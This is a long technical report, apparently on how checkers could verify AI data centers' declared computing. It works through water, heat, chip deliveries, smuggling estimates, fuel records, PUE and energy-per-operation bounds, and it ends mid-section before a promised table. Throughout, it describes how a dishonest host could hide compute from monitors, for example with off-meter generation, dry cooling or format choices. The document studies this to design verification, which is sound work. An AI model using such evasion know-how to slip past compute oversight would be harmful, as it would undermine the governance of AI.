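At a data center, a checker could install an equivalent monitor on the pipes between the computer halls and the outdoor cooling equipment. Its readings would include heat from electricity generated on site, and it would work whether or not the cooling used water outdoors. But the host would have to let the checker in, and inspectors would need to trace the pipes to make sure no second loop carried heat around the sensors. The checker would control this meter, but it would be inside the facility, so it is closer to the on-site sensors in Baker and colleagues' scheme than to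 a utility record.

### Sites that use little water

A host can remove most of the water signal by using dry coolers. These work like car radiators, with fans blowing outside air over pipes of warm liquid, so no water evaporates. Dry coolers raised electricity use in older data centers because the chips there needed cold air or water. Some new AI racks can take liquid at 45°C. Masanet calculates that outside air as warm as 40°C could cool these racks without a chiller, which covers most climates for most of the year.

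A dry site still has to fill its main cooling loop once. Masanet estimates that this takes 468 to 1,500 m³ of water for 100 MW of IT power, an amount the example site with fully evaporative cooling would use in two to six hours at full load. After the fill, a dry site's water bill mostly reflects its toilets, kitchens and humidifiers, so a checker learns almost nothing from it about the chips.

A host that advertises "closed-loop" cooling could be using almost no water or a great deal. The term means that the liquid in the pipes circulates without being exposed to the air, and practically every liquid-cooled AI site can claim that for the loop that cools its chips. The heat may still end up in an evaporative tower. In a closed-circuit cooling tower, for example, the liquid stays in its pipes while water sprayed over the pipes evaporates.

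Mixed systems, such as dry coolers that spray water into the incoming air on hot days, are even harder to interpret. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), on data centers and public water systems, explains that a dry cooler depends on the ordinary air temperature, whereas evaporation can cool toward the wet-bulb temperature, which is lower unless the air is saturated. Water use at such a site may therefore jump in a heat wave and drop to zero in cool weather while the computers do the same work.

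It is hard to estimate how many of the AI sites built in 2025 and 2026 use dry cooling. Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Google's data centers use evaporative cooling and the rest use air cooling or recycled water, but those figures include old sites and sites that do no AI work. Google also says it chooses air cooling or recycled water for new data centers where the local water source is at high risk. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has air-cooled condensers. The elevenfold spread between the projections for 2030 suggests that researchers disagree on how far the shift will go, so a checker has to establish the cooling type at each site. Satellite images can often help.

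With dry cooling, some of the evidence appears in the electricity bill instead of the water bill. Google's Koley told Axios that air cooling uses on average 10 percent more energy than evaporative cooling, and roughly double that on a hot day. The rest of the evidence is in the warm air leaving the outdoor fans. With the 10°C rise assumed earlier, the example site's fans move about 10,000 m³ of air per second at full load. If each fan moved 6 m³ per second, there would be around 1,700 fans. A checker could sample some of them with a drone, but a 1°C error in the temperature rise would change the heat estimate by 10 percent, and the airflow would probably be at least as uncertain. With a 10 percent error in each, the combined error would be about 14 percent, close to the 19 percent that the dishonest host is hiding.

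### Heat that somebody buys

Hot liquid from AI racks is also easier to sell than lukewarm air from older servers. The buyer, such as a district heating network, typically pays according to a heat meter. The meter measures flow and temperature at the connection, just as the IAEA's monitor does at a reactor. The buyer doesn't want to pay for heat it never received, and its accounts give a checker a record that the host can't quietly revise.

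The quantities of reused heat tend to be small so far. *The AI boom is giving data center waste heat a second life* (Daftari, 2026) describes a 400 kW data center that heats two swimming pools in Manchester, England. The example site releases 300 times as much heat at full load, which is more than the pools in most places could use. Daniel Friedrich, a professor of energy systems at the University of Edinburgh, told Daftari that the economics depend on nearby demand, the temperature the customer needs, and whether anyone wants the heat in summer. Friedrich estimates that heat sales would cover only about 3 to 5 percent of an operator's annualized costs.

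Sold heat gives a minimum for the site's energy use, usually one well below the actual figure. If a heat pump raised the temperature before the sale, the checker would have to subtract the pump's electricity from the heat sold. At a site with cooling towers, the checker has to add the sold heat to the estimate from water use, because that heat left the site without evaporating any water.

The minimum would not expose a host that reported using 55,000 MWh of electricity instead of 68,000, unless a customer had bought more heat than the reported electricity could supply. It could expose a false claim that the site was closed. If the host reported a shutdown for all of March and the heating network paid for 3,000 MWh of heat from the site that month, the host would have to show what else had produced it, such as a boiler.

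## What do deliveries of chips, equipment and fuel reveal?

Other companies supply a data center's chips, transformers and fuel, and they keep records of what they delivered. Records of chip and electrical equipment deliveries put an upper limit on how much computing a site could do, since a hall with 69,000 H100s cannot do the work of 100,000. They don't show whether the chips ran at full capacity in a given month or sat idle. Fuel deliveries can show that, at least for electricity the site generates itself, because a generator burns fuel only when it runs.

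### From the factory to the hall

Several companies handle an AI chip before the host does, and each has some record of it.

| Step | Who holds a record | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | Chip factory, memory makers | Chips made for each designer |
| Sale | Chip designer or supplier | Chips delivered to the first buyer |
| Server assembly | Assembler | Which chips went into which servers, and the delivery address |
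| Export and import | Customs agencies, freight companies | Declared contents, value and recipient |
| Installation | Installers, service contractors, landlord | Servers present at a site on a given date |

Chip fabrication is the easiest step to monitor because so few companies do it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. It also dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database of how much of this capacity the leading chip designers use. Such records can put an upper limit on estimates of how many chips exist worldwide, but they don't show which site a chip will go to.

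Servers are often assembled outside the country where they are installed. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has mass-produced server racks in Johor, Malaysia, since 2023, and the American company Super Micro can make up to 5,000 racks a month there. Chips that arrive in Malaysia may therefore soon leave inside finished servers. A checker who counted every imported chip as installed there would place the re-exported ones in the wrong country.

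Customs agencies record every declared shipment, but their categories are broad. Heading 8471 of the international tariff code covers both laptops and AI servers. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. These figures don't show how much of the hardware was for AI.

The description on a customs form also comes from the shipper, who may lie. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes 72 server units declared as "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a similar case four months later, in which the servers were declared as electric components. Malaysia has required permits for shipping AI chips of US origin since 2025, so an accurate description would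 have prompted questions.

A record of installation would be the most useful to a checker, but it can go out of date. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, describes a $120 million order large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

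Some hosts design their own chips, which leaves fewer outside records. Google designs its own, but Broadcom supplies them, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. At Horinger, Huawei sells the chips and is also the host, so a checker could not rely on an independent seller's invoice and would need evidence from the factory that made the chips.

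Suppose the host of the example site left a fifth of its chips out of its report and declared 55,200 H100s. If the assembler's records showed 69,000 delivered to that address, the host would have to account for the other 13,800. It might say some had failed and others had gone to another site. With a list of serial numbers, the checker could ask to see those chips. The records would be less useful if the host had reported every chip it bought openly and obtained the unreported ones through smugglers.

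### Owners and locations

Most published figures count chips by owner, not by site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to owners using sellers' financial disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports of large purchases. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's mid-2026 account, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (78 percent) to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

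Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could trace many of these chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, because it is about 14 times the number of chips at the example site.

The total has grown since then, and Broadcom's shipments in that one quarter equal 4 percent of it. Corrections can change the total as much as growth can. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, around 5 percent of its total, after finding that it had in effect counted some of Oracle's chips twice. Ownership is clearest for the largest owners. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

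A checker can't tell which building a chip is in just from knowing who owns it. Large owners have many sites, often in several countries, and their financial reports do not list chips by building. If the example site's host owned a million chips, it could move 13,800 from one site's inventory to another's without changing the company's total.

It is also uncertain when delivered chips start running. Sellers count a chip as sold when they deliver it to their immediate customer, who may be a server assembler. Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months after the hardware arrives. Some chips wait much longer. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. These chips draw no power in storage. An H200 has the same power rating as an H100, so at 1.45 kW each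 they would draw about 870 MW of IT power in a working data center.

Owners also rent out chips, and Epoch AI attributes a rented chip to the cloud company, not the AI developer using it. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a separate database for users. A third database covers location, but only by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself.

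### Smuggling as a measure of error

Since 2022, the US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers get around the restrictions by buying chips through companies in other countries, so a seller's records may place a chip in Singapore or Thailand when it is in a Chinese data center. Estimates of this smuggling give some idea of how wrong supply records can be.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news investigations allege were diverted or went missing. It discounts that number for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the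 number of vendors in China's gray market by the number of chips each handles, which gives a median of about 700,000.

The interval is wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent, a range that changes the total by a factor of eight.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. Epoch AI's central figure for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 physical chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand for 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's gray-market calculation borrows heavily from the CNAS model, so a mistake in the number of vendors could affect both.

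An error of 660,000 H100-equivalents is roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but about a third of China's. Supply records could therefore be badly wrong for a state under export controls, even when they work well for the world as a whole or for a company that buys openly from Nvidia.

Trade data suggest very different amounts of chip smuggling depending on the method. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is almost 240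 times the C4ADS total.

Some of the gap may come from differences in how countries record trade. China generally records imports by the country that made the goods, so when a Malaysian server travels through Hong Kong, China can record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how many chips were smuggled.

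Even a chip manufacturer can struggle to reconcile deliveries with installed chips, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 through November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It also said it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them reported that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

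If Nvidia's later count is right, an incomplete audit explains most of the 50,000 missing chips. That would also weaken Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, published before that count became public, because Megaspeed accounts for 111,000 of the list's roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents. However, Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

A checker can sometimes test a delivery record against the power capacity of local data centers. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 MW of data-center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred MW. Either the firm occupied a large share of the country's data-center capacity or most of the servers went elsewhere.

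Following chips from the factory would be easier than reconstructing years later where they went. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would track all new AI chips and ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. For chips already in circulation, the treaty would rely on intelligence agencies, mandatory reporting, power monitoring and inspections. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest among US policymakers in location verification (methods for determining where a chip is).

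### Transformers, generators and permits

Large transformers are useful to follow because relatively few factories make them, delivery can take years, and moving one by road usually requires a permit for an oversized load. An order can reveal a planned site long before any chips arrive. Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and for a data center that rating is only slightly higher than the number of megawatts the transformer can supply. But an order for two 130 MVA transformers could mean a 120 MW site with a full spare or a site that will eventually draw 240 MW.

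Orders for gas turbines and engines show that a site may have power that the utility meter doesn't measure. The manufacturer knows the model and the buyer but may not know where the equipment ends up, because developers resell their places in the order queue and leasing companies move trailer-mounted turbines between sites.

In the US, an air-quality permit links the equipment to an address. It gives the size of each generator and commonly lists the fuel and any limit on running hours. For emergency generators, regulators often assume 500 hours of running a year when they calculate the most a site could emit, but this figure doesn't show how long the generators actually run. The equipment on site can also differ from what the permits cover. At Colossus, aerial images showed more than twice as many turbines as the permits covered.

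Backup generators used to be a fairly good guide to a site's peak load, but they are less reliable for sites that train AI models. A data center that serves banks or hospitals needs enough diesel generators to carry its whole load, plus spares, because those customers cannot tolerate an outage. Training software regularly saves the state of the model, so a run can resume from the last save after an outage. The operator loses some hours of work, which may cost less than buying a hundred megawatts of diesel generators that would rarely run.

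Full backup for the example site would take 40 generators of 3 MW each, or perhaps 48 with spares. If the host used the site only for training and backed up just the network, storage and some of the cooling, it might install 10. A checker who assumed full backup would then estimate the site at 30 MW instead of 120 MW. Generator counts are also harder to interpret at sites that run on their own gas plants, because spare turbines may take the place of diesel backup.

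### Electricity that bypasses the utility meter

A utility meter is accurate to about half a percent, but it doesn't count electricity from generators on the host's side of it. The dishonest host could use this to make its false report look true. If it had bought 55,000 of its 68,000 MWh from the grid and generated the other 13,000 on site, the utility's records would match the report exactly. Gas engines with an average output of 18 MW would be enough to do this.

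On-site generation is now common at the largest new AI sites, mainly because a grid connection can take years and developers can often get turbines or engines running sooner. Both Abilene and Colossus used it early on. It is harder to say what share of new sites have it, because developers have announced many gas plants that they may never build, and the EIA's yearly survey of US generators, Form EIA-860, covers only plants of at least 1 MW that connect to the grid. A site that runs entirely on its own power does not have to appear in the survey.

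### From gas to megawatt-hours

The US gas trade measures energy in British thermal units (BTU). One BTU is about 1,055 joules, roughly the heat from burning a match, and 1 MWh equals 3.412 million BTU. A generator turns only part of the fuel's energy into electricity, so it needs more than that. The fuel it burns per unit of electricity is its heat rate:

fuel burned = electricity generated × heat rate

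If the example site generated all its own power at full load with a heat rate of 9 million BTU per MWh, it would burn:

120 MW × 24 hours × 9 million BTU per MWh ≈ 26,000 million BTU per day

That is about 25 million cubic feet of gas. A checker who knows the gas delivery can divide by the heat rate to get the electricity, but the answer depends on the type of generator:

| Type of generator | Approximate heat rate (million BTU per MWh) | Average output from the same gas |
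|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant, which also uses the exhaust heat | 7 | 154 MW |
| Large gas engine | 8.5 | 127 MW |
| Efficient simple turbine | 9 | 120 MW |
| Ordinary simple turbine | 10 | 108 MW |
| Small or old turbine | 12 | 90 MW |

A checker who doesn't know what kind of generator the site has could therefore be wrong by more than a quarter. A permit that lists the generator model narrows the range considerably, but a turbine's heat rate still rises at part load and tends to rise in hot weather. At the example site, a 5 percent error would be about 6 MW, the power used by roughly 3,400 H100s.

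Another error comes from mixing two definitions of the energy in gas. US suppliers bill by the higher heating value, which includes the heat that the water vapor in the exhaust would release if it condensed. Turbine manufacturers often quote heat rates using the lower heating value, which excludes that heat. For natural gas, the higher value is about 11 percent larger, so a checker who divided the energy on a gas bill by a manufacturer's lower-value heat rate would overestimate the electricity generated by about 11 percent.

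These errors matter less when the site generates only part of its power. The dishonest host's 13,000 MWh would take 117,000 million BTU of gas at a heat rate of 9 million BTU per MWh. A checker who considered every heat rate from 7 to 12 would conclude that the generators had made between 9,750 and 16,700 MWh. Adding the 55,000 MWh from the grid gives a total of about 65,000 to 72,000 MWh, and even the lowest figure contradicts the host's report.

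### Pipeline postings, invoices and emissions records

Some of the gas data are public. Federal rules require US interstate pipelines to post online the capacity of each delivery point and the amount of gas scheduled there. Pipelines schedule gas several times a day, so the postings can show a change in a site's demand almost immediately. In the case of the dishonest host, the postings would show about 3,900 million BTU of gas a day going to a site that the host claimed used only grid power.

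This works only if the site has its own delivery point. Many sites buy gas from a local distribution company, whose delivery point may serve a whole city. The postings also show how much gas was scheduled, which can differ from how much flowed. Pipelines that operate within one state generally don't have to post this data. Federal regulators tried to require it of the larger ones, but an appeals court struck the rule down in 2011. That leaves a large gap in Texas, which has an extensive network of such pipelines.

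The supplier's invoice is better evidence because it is based on a meter at the site's boundary that the supplier normally owns. Good gas meters are accurate to about 1 percent, so nearly all the uncertainty in the electricity estimate would come from the heat rate. Sites rarely store much pipeline gas, so a month's deliveries are close to that month's consumption. As with electricity bills, a checker would usually need the host's consent or a legal order to see the invoices.

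Diesel, however, can sit in tanks for years, so a delivery in March may replace fuel that the generators burned in January. Long-term use would still be easy to notice, because running the whole example site on diesel at the same heat rate of 9 would take about 190,000 gallons a day, or about 24 tanker trucks.

Emissions records can give the most detail. Under US federal programs for acid rain and smog, many power plants record their fuel energy, emissions and electrical output every hour, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the data. With the output figure, a checker doesn't have to guess the heat rate. Without it, a checker can still calculate how much fuel was burned from the carbon dioxide emissions, since natural gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide per million BTU. The example site would emit around 1,400 tonnes a day at full load.

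These programs mostly cover units that serve generators larger than 25 MW and produce electricity for sale. Eight 16 MW turbines, each below that size, could run the whole example site. The programs may also not cover a host that generates power only for itself.

The plant's operator supplies the hourly records. It installs and maintains the instruments that measure the exhaust or fuel flow, arranges the required accuracy tests, and sends the data to the EPA every quarter. The agency checks the data and can audit the plant, and a false record can bring legal penalties. The yearly emissions totals that many permits require are usually weaker evidence, because the operator often calculates them from its own log of running hours or fuel. If the host runs the generators, both kinds of record are the host's own statements. If a separate power company runs them and sells the electricity to the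 host, that company files the records and needs its own accurate meter for billing.

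## How much computing does a measured amount of electricity represent?

A utility meter can measure the example site's electricity to within about half a percent, but the limits in AI proposals count operations. To get from one to the other, a checker has to estimate how much of the electricity reached the chips and how much arithmetic the chips did with it:

operations = facility energy ÷ PUE ÷ server and network overhead × operations per joule at peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

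An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. At its rated 700 watts, that is 1.41 × 10^12 operations per joule. If the example site's chips reached 40 percent of peak speed during the month in which it used 68,000 MWh, the calculation would be:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facility energy | Meter reading | 68,000 MWh |
| IT energy | ÷ 1.2 (PUE) | 56,700 MWh |
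| Chip energy | ÷ 2.07 (server and network overhead, 1.82 × 1.14) | 27,300 MWh, or 9.8 × 10^13 joules |
| Operations at peak speed | × 1.41 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Operations at the achieved speed | × 0.4 | 5.6 × 10^25 |

Only about 40 percent of the metered electricity runs the AI chips. The rest goes to cooling, electrical losses, ordinary processors, fans and network switches.

The host's false figure of 55,000 MWh would convert to 4.5 × 10^25 operations. The difference of 1.1 × 10^25 operations is about ten times the lowest proposed ban threshold. But it is only 19 percent of the total, and a wrong value at any one of these steps could easily cause an error that large.

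### Choosing a PUE

Suppose the utility meter shows a steady 120 MW. The IT equipment draws 83 MW if the PUE is 1.44 and 110 MW if it is 1.09. The 27 MW difference could run about 18,000 H100s.

Both values come from real data centers. The higher value is the average for sites of 20 MW and above in the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI uses the same figure but gives the cutoff as 30 MW. The lower value is the 2025 average for Google's large data centers, according to Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*.

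Newer surveys don't settle which PUE value to use. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52 across all respondents and 1.45 for their largest sites, but says recent builds routinely reach 1.3 or lower. Giving bigger sites more weight lowers the overall average to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). Size alone is also an unreliable guide, since *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (Dietrich and Donnellan, 2025) reports that only 67 percent of sites above 20 MW had a PUE below 1.5.

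A checker who assumed a PUE of 1.48 for the example site, where the true value is 1.2, would underestimate its IT energy by 19 percent. The dishonest host left the same share of the site's electricity out of its report.

A single site's PUE also changes with the seasons. At Google's campus in Storey County, Nevada, it was 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.22 in the third, with a yearly average of 1.14. If a 120 MW site had the same pattern, applying the yearly average to the third quarter would overstate its IT power by about 7 MW. New campuses can also start with a high PUE. Google's first 2026 figures include 1.26 for London and 1.22 for Mesa, Arizona, neither of which had yet reported for a full year.

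A site's own published PUE is usually better than an industry average, but the IT energy figure in that ratio comes from the host's internal meters. A checker who uses the site's PUE is therefore relying on the host's instruments again.

### Chips and achieved speed

The overhead for servers and networks depends on the equipment. With H100s, the AI chips use 48 percent of IT power. For servers without detailed specifications, Epoch AI applies a combined overhead factor of 1.74, based on Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 system, in which the chips use 57 percent.

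The amount of arithmetic per joule has also risen with each generation of chips:

| Nvidia chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Rated power | Trillion operations per joule at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 400 W | 0.78 |
| H100 | 989 | 700 W | 1.41 |
| GB200, each processor | 2,500 | 1,200 W | 2.08 |

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives the GB200 figure from Nvidia's specification for a 72-processor system, which equals 5,000 trillion operations per second for each processor. The specified speed applies only to "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. A checker who missed this distinction would overestimate the computing by a factor of two.

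Chips don't reach their peak speed in real training, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Engineers measure the result as model FLOPs utilization (MFU):

MFU = tokens processed per second × operations per token ÷ peak speed

A token is a word or part of a word. In training, each token takes roughly six operations for every parameter, or adjustable number, that the model uses to process it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, come from running the token forward through the model. The other four come from working backward through the model to correct its errors, which takes about twice as much arithmetic.

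The same guide recommends aiming for an MFU above 40 percent. It attributes the shortfall in large runs to communication, which takes about 10 to 15 percent at 64 chips, and to splitting a model into four successive stages, which leaves chips idle for another 15 to 25 percent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21 percent for steady training on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. Both figures leave out arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory, so the hardware did somewhat more work than they suggest.

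If the example site uses H100s with a PUE of 1.09 to 1.44 and an MFU of 20 to 40 percent, its 68,000 MWh could represent 2.3 × 10^25 to 6.1 × 10^25 operations, which is less than a threefold range. If the checker didn't know whether the chips were A100s or GB200s, the range would grow to about sevenfold.

The choice of number format adds to this. Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers, and an H100 that reached 40 percent of its 8-bit peak would do twice as many operations as the table shows. Some reports measure a run in one format against the peak of another. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* compares its 4-bit runs with the 16-bit peak, so a high percentage of peak can reflect faster arithmetic rather than fuller use of the chips.

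### Typical errors without deception

A checker who knew the chips and the workload could do much better than this. That would require predicting a cluster's expected speed and power from its workload and specifications, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Enskat and Wiesner (2026) studied part of this problem on single chips in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*. They made almost 3,000 training runs on six chip models from Nvidia and AMD, and fitted a straight line relating MFU to power for each chip model.

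The lines predicted power with an average error of around 10 percent. When Enskat and Wiesner fitted a separate line for each combination of number format and batch size (the number of examples a chip processes together), the error fell to about 1 percent. Repeated runs of the same workload also differed by about 1 percent.

These are errors in predicting power from computing. A checker needs to estimate computing from power, which makes the percentage errors larger because a chip draws a lot of power even when it does little arithmetic. On the A100, each percentage point of MFU added about 4.5 W. If the chip drew 300 W at an MFU of 40 percent, a 10 percent error in power would be 30 W, equivalent to nearly 7 percentage points of MFU, or 17 percent of the computing. A 1 percent error in power would change the computing estimate by less than 2 percent.

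The L4, a small Nvidia chip, is an extreme case because it draws about 64 W when idle and at most 72 W when busy. Its power is therefore a poor guide to how much computing it does, even though the fitted line predicted that power to within 3.5 percent, the line's best result for any of the six chips.

Electricity use is also a poor guide to computing when chips spend most of their time waiting for memory. At a batch size of 128, MFU was between 28 and 44 percent. At a batch size of one, the chips ran at less than 1.3 percent of peak speed but still drew about 60 percent as much power. Large training runs normally avoid such small batches.

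A site that answers users' questions may not be able to control the size of its batches, which depends on how many requests arrive at once. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that one H100 used 43 to 47 times less energy per generated token when it handled 64 requests together than when it handled one. The number of operations per token hardly changes, so almost all of the difference comes from the energy used per operation. The same amount of electricity could therefore represent very different amounts of computing on a quiet night and a busy afternoon at the same site.

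### Why an operation has no fixed energy cost

Even a chip that is busy with arithmetic can use very different amounts of energy for each operation. Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard description of a chip's power:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead includes electrical leakage, memory and whatever else the chip draws without computing. The energy per operation comes from charging and discharging the tiny capacitances of transistors and wires:

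energy per operation = share of the circuitry that switches × capacitance per operation × voltage²

Kimpson and colleagues measured how far these terms can vary on an A100. They used matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI, because the matrix sizes give the exact number of operations. They tried 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use.

| What changes | Why the energy changes | Ratio of highest to lowest |
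|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers need more circuitry per multiplication | 13.5 |
| Data values | Fewer bits flip when successive numbers are alike | 1.88 |
| Memory use | Data from more distant memory passes through more circuits | 1.04 |
| Voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 (estimated) |

The most efficient combination used 0.786 picojoules (pJ, or trillionths of a joule) per operation and the least efficient used 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much. At those rates, a chip drawing 240 W could be doing roughly 305 trillion operations per second or 12 trillion, and a checker couldn't determine which from a power reading alone.

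Memory use made little difference because matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger effect for work that depends more on memory. They couldn't control the chip's clock speed, which determines its voltage, so the last row is based on the general assumption that voltage can vary by about 10 percent either way.

Number format also has a large effect on the power newer chips draw. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) found that a Blackwell chip drew 16.75 W in a test with 4-bit numbers and up to 46 W with 8-bit numbers. But shorter numbers don't always save energy. In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), 8-bit arithmetic sometimes used more energy than 16-bit at batch sizes of 8 to 16, partly because converting between formats takes extra steps.

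It isn't always clear what should count as one operation, either. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) describes a way to multiply 32-bit numbers by splitting each into three 16-bit pieces, which takes nine multiplications instead of one. On a GB200, this was about 40 percent more energy-efficient than the direct method. A checker who counted every multiplication would record far more computing for the split method, even though it used less energy to get the same answer.

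A host that wanted to conceal computing could exploit this variation, since it controls what its chips do and how they run.

### The largest amount of computing that energy can't exclude

Kimpson and colleagues calculate a ratio, β, that measures how much undeclared work could fit within a given energy reading. It is the largest number of undeclared operations consistent with the reading, divided by the number of operations the chip could do in the declared format over the same period. A β of 0.2 would mean that the checker can't rule out undeclared computing equal to a fifth of the chip's capacity.

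Two limits apply, and β is the smaller of them:

energy limit = [h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP ÷ F] ÷ r_undeclared

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of the chip's declared-format capacity that the declared work uses | 0.42 in the worst case |
| r_low, r_high | Lowest and highest energy per declared operation | 1.10 and 2.19 pJ |
| r_undeclared | Lowest energy per undeclared operation | 0.51 pJ |
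| ΔP | Uncertainty in the overhead | 41.2 W |
| F | Peak speed in the declared format (16-bit) | 312 trillion operations per second |
| γ | Peak speed in the undeclared format (8-bit) relative to F | 2 |

In one second, for example, the declared work on one chip uses 42 percent of capacity, or 131 trillion operations. That work could take from 144 to 287 joules depending on the data, and the checker has to accept any figure in that range. Uncertainty about overhead widens the range by another 41 joules. If the true values are at the bottom of both ranges, 184 joules could have gone to undeclared work without making the total look too high. That is enough for 361 trillion operations at 0.51 pJ each.

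Time also limits how many of these operations the chip can do. The declared work leaves 58 percent of the second free, enough for 362 trillion 8-bit operations. This is almost the same as the other limit, 361 trillion. Dividing that lower figure by the chip's 16-bit capacity of 312 trillion gives β = 1.16.

β can exceed one because its unit is the chip's capacity in the declared format, and undeclared work might use a faster one. It also depends on how busy the chip is. With less declared work, the energy limit is tighter because there is less uncertainty about where the energy went. With more, the chip has less time to spare, and at full declared use β falls to zero.

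The 1.10 and 2.19 pJ figures are the lowest and highest of the 16-bit measurements, so the calculation assumes that the checker has confirmed the declared format. The overhead figure comes from 25 readings of an idle chip, which ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 W depending on what the chip had just been doing, plus a 5 percent allowance for measurement error. To get a figure for undeclared work, Kimpson and colleagues added varying amounts of 8-bit arithmetic to a fixed ten-second schedule. Total energy rose by 0.53 pJ per added operation, and they used the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.51 pJ.

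If the undeclared work had to be 16-bit, β would be 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable if the purpose is to train a leading AI model. It is weaker for recent chips, given Epoch AI's view that most such training runs already use 8-bit numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* studies training with 4-bit numbers, which a GB200 can process about four times as fast as 16-bit ones. The capacity limit would therefore be looser on that chip than on an A100, although the energy limit might still keep β low.

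The value of 1.16 is a ceiling. Kimpson and colleagues tested how much undeclared work a chip could actually fit in by comparing pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work and used nearly the same energy, but one also did undeclared computing. In the largest case that passed their energy test, the extra work equaled 41 percent of the chip's declared-format capacity, which shows that the ambiguity is at least 0.41. The declared work in that case used 21.6 percent of capacity, and the formula's ceiling at that level is 0.72. The measured figure is lower because the formula uses the least favorable value for every quantity, and no run reached all of those values at once.

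### Information that narrows the range

β falls sharply if the checker knows more than the energy total. In this table, each row keeps the information from the rows above:

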